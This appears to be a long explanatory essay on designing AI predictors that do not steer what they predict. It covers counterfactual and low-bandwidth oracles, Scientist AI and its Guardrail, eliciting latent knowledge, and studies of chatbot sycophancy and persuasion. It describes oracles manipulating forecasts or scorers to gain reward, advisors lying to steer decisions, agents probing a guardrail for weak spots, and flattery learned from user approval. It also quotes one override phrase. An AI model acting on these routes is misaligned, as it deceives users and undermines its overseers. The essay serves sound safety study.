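where $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the oracle's answer, $S$ is a proper scoring rule, and $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The answer affects the reward only during an erasure, when it can't affect the world. The oracle therefore does best by reporting $E(F\mid E)$, the value it would expect if nobody read its answer. The design is "counterfactual" because people usually do read it.

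Armstrong and O'Rorke wanted this to hold for an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would gain the maximum reward by escaping. They assumed that at least one possible message would persuade people to let it out. In their design, the oracle gains nothing by sending that message, because if people read it, the oracle has already received a reward of zero, and if they don't, nobody lets it out.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) show the same thing with a diagram in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. A causal influence diagram includes the system's decision and its reward, and has an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. They prove that a system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another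 from the state of the world to the reward. A counterfactual oracle lacks the second arrow when people read its answer and the first during an erasure, so it never has both a reason to influence the world and the means to do so.

A diagram leaves out any arrow that its designers didn't think of. For example, if the oracle could tamper with the automatic scorer, it could do so during an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rorke explicitly assume that the oracle can't tamper with the scorer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly after information about a scorer, so this assumption needs safeguards to support it.

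### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to forecasts. If nobody sees the oracle's forecast, the companies make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people do see it, a company with a baseline profit of $b$ and a forecast of $x$ actually makes

$$0.7b+0.6x.$$

For a company with a baseline of 6, a counterfactual oracle should say 6. Once people have read that, the company makes $0.7\times6+0.6\times6=7.8$.

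The self-consistent forecast satisfies $x=4.2+0.6x$, so $0.4x=4.2$ and $x=10.5$. An oracle that earns its reward from published forecasts would say 10.5, and the company would make exactly that. Repeated retraining gets there too: after a forecast of 6 come forecasts of 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and so on towards 10.5. (If each extra point of forecast added more than one point of profit, the forecasts would instead run away.)

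The oracle in the experiment was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it learned only from erasures. Its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. According to the formula, even a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle's published forecasts are off by $0.3b$, or 7.5 for the most profitable company, and their average squared error across all 26 companies is about 19.

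The experiment confirms that a system can learn to answer the counterfactual question. It doesn't test whether the design would restrain a manipulative oracle, because a network this simple can't plan a manipulation.

### What the counterfactual oracle costs

The most obvious drawback of a counterfactual oracle is that it predicts what would have happened if people hadn't asked, when they want to know what will happen. The difference doesn't matter when a forecast has little effect on the outcome, as with the weather. When a prediction is self-defeating, the counterfactual answer may be more useful. For example, if the oracle predicts that an epidemic will grow and officials respond by stopping it, the forecast was useful even though it turned out to be wrong.

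The design also doesn't make answers harmless. In the first bank example, if the chance of failure would be 5% without a published forecast, the oracle forecasts 5% and nothing happens. But if rumors have already raised that chance to 40%, the oracle's 40% forecast makes depositors panic and the bank almost certainly fails, even though the oracle had no incentive to cause a run.

An erasure during an epidemic leaves officials without the oracle's advice, and they mustn't put the same question to a second oracle. If they did, the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer, and the forecasts could become self-fulfilling again. Feedback is also scarce. An oracle that answers one question a day, with one answer in a hundred erased, would receive a reward fewer than four times a year, unless its designers also gave it practice questions whose answers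 nobody reads.

Finally, an automatic system must be able to check the answer after an erasure. The question "Will this treatment work?" qualifies only if doctors test the treatment even though nobody has seen the oracle's answer. Forecasts of prices and case numbers meet this requirement much more easily than vaccine designs or long plans do.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, takes a related approach and constructs a counterfactual oracle as one example. In his method, a system works out the best action in a world model that deliberately differs from reality, then performs that action in the real world. An oracle built this way would compute the best answer in a model where nobody reads it. The design's safety then depends on whether designers can find and change the right part of the system's world model.

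### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can say. Designers draw up a list of answers that they believe are safe, and the oracle picks one. In the extreme case, it can only say yes or no. A message that would persuade readers to release the oracle is not on the list. If designers want to allow free text, they can estimate how long the shortest dangerous message would be and permit only shorter ones.

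The reward must cover one question at a time. Ten yes-or-no answers can spell out any of 1,024 messages, and a few thousand can spell out a short computer program. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions could give answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. If each answer is scored before the next question begins, and later rewards don't count, the oracle can't increase its reward by preparing for later questions. This doesn't stop a reckless user from asking for a dangerous program one bit at a time. Splitting one question between several oracles raises a similar problem if they can collude.

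The oracle's reward tells it what the list is for. If $L$ is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week, the reward for naming company $o$ could be

$$R(o)=\frac{|L|-r(o)}{|L|-1},$$

where $|L|$ is the number of companies and $r(o)$ is the rank of company $o$ at the end of the week. Naming the best performer earns 1, and naming the worst earns 0. The reward can even depend on people's opinion. To find out which research project to fund, a foundation could fund the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, and later judge how much better the oracle's choice turned out.

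Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling predictions. If it is asked whether a bank will fail, and answering "yes" would cause a panic, then "yes" might be right 99% of the time and "no" only 95%. The oracle would then say "yes", because that answer is more likely to be right.

Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on whether people hear it, or at least questions for which the best answer stays the same. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. A question about the company with a baseline profit of 6 can fail their test if the oracle may only answer in multiples of 5. If nobody heard the answer, the best choice would be 5. But if people hear it, an answer of 5 produces a profit of 7.2 and an answer of 10 produces 10.2, so the oracle answers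 10, which is closer to the resulting profit.

| Design | Forecast | Actual profit after people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle rewarded on published forecasts | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 6 | 7.8 |
| Low-bandwidth oracle, multiples of 5 only | 10 | 10.2 |

The main drawback of the low-bandwidth oracle is that it can convey very little information. It can only choose from a list of options that people have already thought of, such as forty vaccine designs. Someone also has to draw up that list and judge correctly that everything on it is safe.

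### Forecasts that depend on what people do

Sometimes no self-consistent forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified version of the Covid-19 pandemic in which officials introduce social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%. A forecast above 50% leads to distancing and few cases, while any other forecast leads to no distancing and many cases, so no forecast matches the outcome it produces.

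The remedy is to give two forecasts, one for what happens with distancing and one for what happens without it. Both can be correct whatever the officials decide. Climate scientists do something similar when they predict temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. In the first bank example, the oracle could say that failure is unlikely if depositors stay calm and almost certain if they panic.

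This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it is conditional on. If people also stay at home on their own initiative after reading the forecast, a forecast conditional only on official policy can still be wrong.

Conditional forecasts give an advisor a new incentive to lie, because it can influence which action people take. Othman and Sandholm demonstrated this in 2010 with an example that fits a choice between two treatments. Treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. If the advisor reports both rates honestly, doctors choose A, and the advisor's expected squared error is 0.25. If it says instead that A cures 20%, doctors choose B, and nobody discovers the lie because nobody uses A. The advisor told the truth about B, and its expected error is only about 0.19 because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

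Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary proper scoring rule removes this temptation in general, and they describe two ways to avoid it. The first is to reward the advisor for how well the decision turns out, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make it worth steering people to a worse choice. But then somebody has to write down what counts as a good outcome, which is the same problem genies pose.

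The second is to subtract the part of the error that comes from the event being unpredictable. In the formula for squared error, this means scoring only $(p-q)^2$ and dropping $q(1-q)$. Nobody knows $q$, but doctors can estimate it without bias from the results of two or more patients who received the same treatment. The advisor then has no reason to steer doctors to the more predictable treatment, but it can lie about the treatment they don't use without hurting its score, unless they sometimes pick treatments at random. In the bank example, the forecasts of 5% and 99% would both get a perfect score, so the advisor would have no reason to announce a run, but no reason to avoid one either. The method would also need several similar banks facing the same forecast, because one bank provides only one result.

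Hudson's solution is to consult at least two advisors and score each by how much it beats the others. With two advisors and squared error, the first one's score is

$$(p_2-q)^2-(p_1-q)^2.$$

The unpredictability of the outcome has canceled out. Suppose both advisors say that treatment A cures 20%, so doctors choose B. If one advisor instead tells the truth about A, and doctors go by the more favorable forecast for each treatment, they switch to A and the honest advisor beats the dishonest one by $0.3^2=0.09$. Lying together is therefore not stable. Overstating B doesn't help either, because doctors would try B and see how well it works.

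Hudson proves that only this kind of zero-sum scoring has the desired effect. In toy experiments, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, and did so faster and more completely than removing the incentive alone. The main proofs assume that every advisor knows the true probabilities and that the advisors don't collude.

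Competition between advisors also can't replace conditional forecasts. If two advisors each publish a single forecast of the chance of a run on the bank, and depositors panic when either forecast is 30% or higher, an advisor can cause a run by forecasting 99%. Its forecast would then be more accurate than a cautious rival's lower one, so zero-sum scoring would reward it for starting the run.

The experiments so far have been small. Armstrong and O'Rorke used a tiny network, Hudson a toy environment, and Boeken and colleagues synthetic data. These experiments test whether the mathematics works as intended, but they don't show how often a large language model would try to steer the events it predicts.

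### Predictive language models

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using language models as pure predictors. It suggests that a model trained on internet text may be predicting what a "camera" would record, meaning the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A prompt sets the condition that some text exists, and the model predicts what goes with it. For example, someone could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the report written a year later. Hubinger and colleagues consider this the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work from such models, but they see potentially fatal risks in it.

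One risk is that the model predicts text written by a malicious AI. If someone asks for a vaccine paper from 2040, and the model predicts that AI systems will write most papers by then, it will produce what such a system would write. If it also predicts that those systems will be malicious, an accurate prediction may be a malicious paper. Hubinger and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that lead the model to predict what trustworthy humans would write.

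Another problem is that a prompt can only specify what the camera would show. A news report that a vaccine worked is evidence that it did, but the report could be mistaken or faked. Someone who asks for a future with a favorable report may get one in which the report is fake.

Their proposal also assumes that the model is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never picks an early output to make later ones easier. A model that wasn't myopic might begin a story in a way that makes the rest easier to predict, which is harmless. But if it could affect the world outside the text, it might try to make the world more predictable too. Hudson, citing Hubinger and colleagues, points out that in the worst case this would threaten human survival, because people would be easier to predict if they were dead.

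Hubinger and colleagues think training is more likely to produce myopic prediction than most other aims because it is simple. They acknowledge that a language model could instead maximize its long-run accuracy. Both kinds of model would behave much the same on a fixed collection of old text, because their predictions can't change the text that follows.

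## Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

Scientist AI is a proposal for training a predictor that is very unlikely to steer the events it predicts. Its main author, Yoshua Bengio, won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build the system.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed an AI that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions. They wanted it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents that nobody fully trusts, and help researchers design safer superintelligent systems. In the summer of 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues gave a formal mathematical argument about a single component, the Predictor, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested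 AI Predictor*.

The proposal to train a predictor with no stake in the outcome starts from the worry that current training gives language models goals nobody chose. The models learn to imitate people and may pick up human goals such as self-preservation. Developers then reward answers that raters like, which can produce sycophancy.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, break agency down into the actions open to a system, its preferences about outcomes, and its intelligence. LawZero wants a highly intelligent system with few available actions and no preferences. Even a simple program that sorts photographs can have a preference in this sense. If its designers count mistakes about one category double, it favors that category.

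### From "someone claimed X" to "X is true"

If a website says that a vaccine prevents a disease, an ordinary language model learns that such words tend to follow one another. Scientist AI's training data would instead record that this website made this claim on this date, which is true even if the vaccine doesn't work. Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting contextualization. Only direct measurements, the output of programs that have been run, and proven results enter the data as facts. If people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, a model trained on the rewritten data would mostly learn more about the people making those claims.

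The system must then infer whether the claim is true. It treats "the vaccine works" as a latent variable, which nobody has observed directly but which helps explain what people did observe. Whenever a record shows that somebody claimed X, a component called the Explainer must generate "X is true" as a possible explanation, and it can also generate others, such as "the author sells the vaccine".

Here is an example with invented numbers. Before anyone says anything, the vaccine has a 50% chance of working. An independent laboratory would announce success 90% of the time if the vaccine works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. After the laboratory announces success, the probability that the vaccine works is

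$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3}=0.75.$$

The manufacturer would announce success 95% of the time if the vaccine works and 90% of the time if it doesn't. Its announcement alone therefore raises the probability that the vaccine works to only about 51%.

The Predictor's target is the result of doing this with all the data at once, which statisticians call the Bayesian posterior. If $P_0$ is the prior, meaning the probabilities before any data, and $D_n$ is the dataset of $n$ records, the posterior probability of statement $y$ in context $x$ is

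$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n).$$

Nobody can compute this exactly for every statement in English, so the Predictor, $Q$, is a neural network that approximates it. It might return 0.05 for "It will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030." For a harder question, the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the lines of a proof sketch, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the Explainer to be trustworthy, because the Predictor evaluates its proposals.

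Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the kinds of theory it can consider and the data, and not on the effects those answers might have. An honest predictor can still be wrong. In their 2025 paper, they claimed that more computing power would make Scientist AI both safer and more accurate, because it would bring the training closer to its single best solution.

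### Withholding an answer

The Predictor answers every question, and ordinary code around it, called the Scaffold, controls which answers the user receives. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that estimate, the Scaffold checks how likely a harm specified by the designers would be if the user received the estimate and if the user received nothing. In the example, release carries a 30% chance of harm, so the user gets only the message "noprediction".

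Let $H$ be the harmful event. The Scaffold withholds the answer when

$$\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\ge\alpha,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\alpha$ is a limit that the designers choose. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1% (a figure added here for illustration), releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, and the left-hand side would be about 3.7.

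This rule, which Bengio and colleagues call the Guardrail, assumes that withholding an answer is safe. That may not be true in an epidemic, when withholding a vaccine design because somebody might misuse it leaves people ill. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

Contextualization might also offer some protection against users who try to persuade the system to abandon its rules. The Predictor would receive "Ignore all previous instructions" as the fact that somebody wrote those words. An attacker could still target the labeling software.

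### What training may not reward

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove the incentive that led the advisor in the bank example to cause a run. In this kind of training, the effects of a system's answers on the world never influence which system is selected. The rule covers the objective that scores the Predictor, the procedure that adjusts it, and the choice of which saved version to keep. For example, developers may not publish forecasts from ten versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often. They may, however, add what happened after a forecast to the data for a later training run, as one more thing for the Predictor to explain.

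The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and the Guardrail relies on these forecasts. Training scores the Predictor on how closely its forecast of harm matches the posterior, regardless of whether the harm happens.

The rule applies only inside a developer's own process, so customers who buy the predictor with the best record could still favor predictors that steer events.

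To state the rule mathematically, Bengio and colleagues imagine relabeling possible futures. A permitted relabeling $\sigma$ leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, for instance by swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. Let $\nu(Q'\mid Q)$ be the probability that a training step turns predictor $Q$ into $Q'$. Training is consequence-invariant if

$$\nu(\sigma Q'\mid\sigma Q)=\nu(Q'\mid Q)$$

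for every permitted $\sigma$. In other words, training has to treat two predictors alike if they differ only by such a swap.

A finished predictor can satisfy a similar condition, that relabeling leaves its answers unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves one step left or right each turn, and the published forecast can shift the odds of each direction. A predictor that always steers the marker towards +5 fails the condition because it treats +5 and −5 differently. But a predictor that steers the marker back to 0 treats both sides alike and passes, so the condition doesn't exclude all steering. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that it is hard to check from a system's behavior whether its training met the formal requirement. They also haven't worked out exactly how that requirement relates to the plain-language rule.

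Announcing a forecast can help make it come true, so for each forecast the Scaffold might announce, the Predictor estimates what would happen if the Scaffold announced it. As *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out, the Scaffold must still choose when several forecasts are self-consistent. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. By July, Bengio and colleagues also allowed the Scaffold to prefer the forecast with the lower risk of harm, provided the criterion is explicit and auditors can inspect it.

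The two rules can give different forecasts. For the bank with gradual depositors, the self-consistent forecasts of a run were 10%, 60% and 90%. The first rule would presumably give 60%, the closest to even odds, and the second would give 10%. The second rule seems better for the bank, but under it the system as a whole deliberately steers events, even though the Predictor doesn't.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

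Removing a bad incentive doesn't guarantee a good result, because training also involves chance. Developers start from a network with random settings and feed it data in a random order. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely this process is to produce a dangerous Predictor, which they define as one whose answers, even behind the Guardrail, raise the odds of $H$ by more than the designers accept. Their main theorem says that at every step of training

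$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Both factors are defined by sorting all possible predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper bound on how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

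Take an invented case. Suppose that before training one predictor in ten million is dangerous in the most accurate band, and one in a million in the band with the highest share. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is then one in a million. If training never makes the dangerous fraction of any band more than 50 times larger, $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 50 and the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most

$$50\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{20{,}000}.$$

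If training could make the fraction a million times larger, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

The proof takes only a few lines. In the invented case, no band can have more than 50 dangerous predictors per million, so the average over all bands can't exceed that. The hard part is showing that the two factors are small.

The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires coordination. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) illustrated this with Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player has to make about 100 good moves, random play has a chance of about $10^{-200}$ of getting them all right. The 2026 paper describes a mental-health chatbot with a Predictor as its Guardrail. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, the Predictor would have to wrongly approve 10,000 replies.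 If each error had an independent chance of 1%, the chance of all of them would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

Bengio and colleagues say they assume independence only for illustration, and real errors are unlikely to be independent. A single flaw, such as underestimating the harm of encouraging lonely users to avoid their friends, could cause most of the 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a thousand had that flaw, $R_{\text{shell}}$ could be around one in a thousand. They concede in an appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the kind of error that makes them dangerous is common among predictors with the same loss.

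Rarity is also not enough by itself. Strong Go programs are extremely rare among random networks, but training finds them because it rewards winning. Consequence-invariant training doesn't directly reward harm, but dangerous predictors might share some other feature that training favors, so the argument also needs $C_{\text{bad}}$.

Nobody can directly compute either factor for a real system. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that such predictors are rare, but the search might have missed them, so finding none would not prove it.

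### What the authors leave out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". It is about one danger, that the Predictor develops hidden goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues exclude several others:

- People may misuse an honest Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access, and a public version would refuse questions such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.
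- The Predictor may make honest mistakes. If nothing in the data suggests that a vaccine ingredient is harmful, the posterior won't recognize the danger and neither will the Guardrail.
- Developers may build agents on top of the Predictor, and these could be dangerous even if the Predictor is not.
- Several Predictors may interact, and the theorem covers only one.

They also assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer what the system does later. Even with a perfect Predictor, many answers that are acceptable one at a time could add up to a serious risk. If each answer raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, 1,000 answers would multiply the odds by about 22,000. Designers would have to check for this accumulated risk separately for each use.

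Bengio's own view of the risks makes the exclusion of misuse important. In April 2026, he told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than people losing control of AI by accident, partly because he now sees a way to prevent such accidents. He also noted that somebody could simply remove the Guardrail.

### The diamond in the vault

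An AI can have information that it doesn't report. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that operates a vault with a diamond inside, while the owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal model of the vault may include the theft, but the owners still see a diamond.

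The owners want to ask the AI whether the diamond is there, so they train it on cases where they think they know the answer. It could learn to report what its internal model contains, or to report what a person watching the camera would believe. These methods give different answers only when something has fooled the owners, so training on the owners' judgments can't ensure that the AI learns the first one. If some of those judgments are wrong, training will favor the second. Adding cameras helps only until a thief finds a way to fool those too.

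From the start, Scientist AI treats "the guard said the diamond is there" and "the diamond is there" as different statements with different probabilities, and users can ask about the second. During training, the Predictor has to consider that the guard may have said this because the diamond is there.

This doesn't determine what the words mean inside the network. "The diamond is there" might come to mean "a careful observer would conclude that the diamond is there". Bengio and colleagues expect the changed meaning to fit the data worse, because the same words have to make sense across paraphrases, contradictions and measurements in many fields. After his 2025 talk, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out such a change, and suggested testing whether the Predictor uses words as an ordinary language model does. That test could miss the vault case, because the two meanings differ only where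 ordinary judgment fails.

Bengio and colleagues say they have not fully solved the problem, because a network may contain knowledge that it can't put into words. Bengio claims only that people can trust the system when it is confident, though its answers may omit something it has learned. For example, he and his colleagues argue that with enough computing power, it becomes vanishingly rare for the Predictor to assign a statement a probability above 95% when its posterior probability is below 90%.

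That would help the vault's owners, who could open the door and look whenever the Predictor's answer is uncertain. But the guarantee concerns the questions people are likely to ask, so a thief who looks for a rare exception might still find one.

### Learning causes without acting

A predictor that never acts may have trouble learning what causes what. If healthy people are more likely to get vaccinated, records will show vaccinated people living longer even if the vaccine does nothing. Researchers deal with this by deciding at random who gets the vaccine, which a predictor that never acts can't do.

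Bengio and colleagues answer that the Predictor can learn from experiments other people have run, and that people or the Scaffold can gather more information. The Predictor can also help choose experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one gives a vaccine a 90% chance of working against a new strain while the other gives it 30%. The Predictor would estimate the chance at 60%. Fornasiere and colleagues stress that the Predictor has no drive to find out which theory is right. But researchers who asked it what each theory predicts would see that testing the vaccine on this strain would help them decide between the two.

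This seems a good answer to the claim that such a system couldn't learn about causes, but it doesn't make the system as fast as an agent that runs its own experiments. Speed matters if companies choose whatever works fastest. Bengio and colleagues accept that training the Predictor itself through trial and error in the world would bring back the incentives they want to remove.

### Plans that call for an agent

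Officials could give the Predictor a thousand plans and ask how likely each is to end an epidemic. The plan it rates most likely to work might be to put an autonomous agent in charge, and Armstrong made a similar argument about tools.

Bengio intends to use the Predictor in a similar way. He told Wiblin that if people ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, the answers amount to a policy for an agent. He believes an agent built on the same principles can have the same kind of guarantees, but the 2026 theorem doesn't cover such an agent.

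The Guardrail might reject a dangerous plan if the designers have defined harm well. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say their own definition can be imperfect because it affects only the Guardrail and their analysis of the system.

That is less reassuring once an agent starts searching for plans that the Guardrail will approve. If the Guardrail wrongly passed one harmful plan in a million, an agent that submitted ten million harmful plans would get about ten through. Bengio acknowledged in his 2025 talk that designers will have to prevent agents from exploiting the Guardrail's weaknesses, and said he had plans for doing so.

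### Untested, and possibly too late

The case for Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but provide no finished algorithm for it. They suggest some ways to test their assumptions, such as checking whether the Predictor gives a claim and its translation the same probability, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "somebody said X".

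In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experiment, which used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence of a text and then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. The result is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is being trained, but the experiment didn't test a trained Predictor. The page omits the 2026 safety paper, so there may be other results it doesn't list.

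Larger tests need computing power. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated some for training and evaluating core components at scale. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, LawZero had raised about 35 million dollars, but training a model from scratch to compete with the best would cost billions. Developers could adapt an existing language model for less. Bengio and colleagues think such an experiment could provide useful evidence, but their design starts from random settings so that the Predictor doesn't inherit human drives.

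Critics think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because of the gap in money and time. Wiblin also questioned Bengio's belief that it might be more capable than current models. If it were, Wiblin argued, companies would presumably be investing in it. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to existing methods.

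He argued that even a 1% chance of everyone dying makes the approach worth trying, though he didn't claim that it would be ready in time. That is a good argument for funding the research, but not for relying on it to succeed. He also asked companies not to use untrusted AI to design the next generation of AI.

A Guardrail for existing agents could come sooner than a complete system. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. For example, if an agent proposed to install a software patch, the Predictor could first estimate the likely consequences. The other checks might catch a dangerous patch that the Predictor wrongly judged safe.

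## What advice does to the people who take it

Bengio and his colleagues designed Scientist AI so that its training would never reward it for its effects on people. Developers train today's chatbots differently, by rewarding answers that people like. Hundreds of millions of people talk to these chatbots every week, so researchers can now measure how a machine's advice affects the people who take it. Much of what they have found would also apply to a benevolent advisor.

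### How approval teaches flattery

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of this training, in which developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer and use its predictions to reward the chatbot. These preferences mostly reflect what people liked at the time, not what later turned out to be good for them. If people like an answer slightly more when it agrees with them, the reward favors agreement and training strengthens it, so sycophancy can develop without anyone asking for it.

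On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI had added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company explained that this weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A simplified version shows how that can happen. Let $P$ be an answer's score on the main signal, $T$ its score from users' thumbs, and $w$ the weight of the thumbs. The total reward is

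$$R=(1-w)P+wT.$$

Suppose a user wants to quit a job in a rage. With invented numbers, an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the thumbs ratings count for nothing, the honest answer wins by 8 to 5. If they count for half the total, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5, even though the main signal penalizes flattery as much as before.

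*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that a few testers warned OpenAI that the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because it did well in A/B tests, which compare how users rate two versions. Those tests were unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy, because they measured much the same approval that had caused it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* records that the company also said people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work.

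### What flattery does to judgment

The withdrawn update was an extreme case, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found milder flattery in all 11 models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They report that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did.

They also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these people to be in the wrong, but the models cleared them in 51% of cases on average. The models had to give a verdict without any explanation, and random guessing would have cleared 50%. Since the set contained nobody whom the forum had found innocent, the result can't show whether the models were flattering people or guessing badly. The broader comparison with human advice is better evidence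 of flattery.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in all. In one, 804 people imagined themselves as the person at fault in a quarrel and read an AI's answer that either backed them or criticized them. Those who read the supportive answer rated themselves about 2 points higher on a 7-point scale of how right they were. They were also about 1.5 points less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior.

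In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The effects were smaller but went the same way. People who talked to the flattering chatbot felt about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to make peace. One likely reason is that the flattering chatbot less often mentioned the other person and how things might look to them.

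People preferred the flattering chatbot to the critical one. In both experiments they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants described the critical chatbot that way. These people thought they had received an outside opinion, whereas someone who asks a friend for reassurance usually knows what they are getting.

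Cheng and colleagues told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Because they had deliberately asked people for ambiguous quarrels, this criticism may have been as unfair as the praise. Without a neutral advisor for comparison, the effect of flattery can't be separated from the effect of scolding. The experiment does show that a short conversation can shift how people judge their own conduct. Its evidence on dependence is weaker, because people said they would come back but nobody checked whether they did.

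If people rate flattering answers higher, and developers train on those ratings, the next model may flatter more. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude: conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. Even a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes chose the riskier one. Developers can break this cycle by measuring and penalizing flattery, as OpenAI's main training signal apparently did until the company weakened it. But users will like the resulting answers less, at least at first.

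### An advisor that argues better than people do

Flattery leaves people's opinions as they are or pushes them further in the same direction. AI can also persuade people to change their opinions, and it has become better at this than human experts, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

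In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were randomly assigned to talk to an AI or a human, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics. Talking to the AI about the policy shifted people's ratings about 13 points more than the control conversation did.

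| Persuaders | Shift compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

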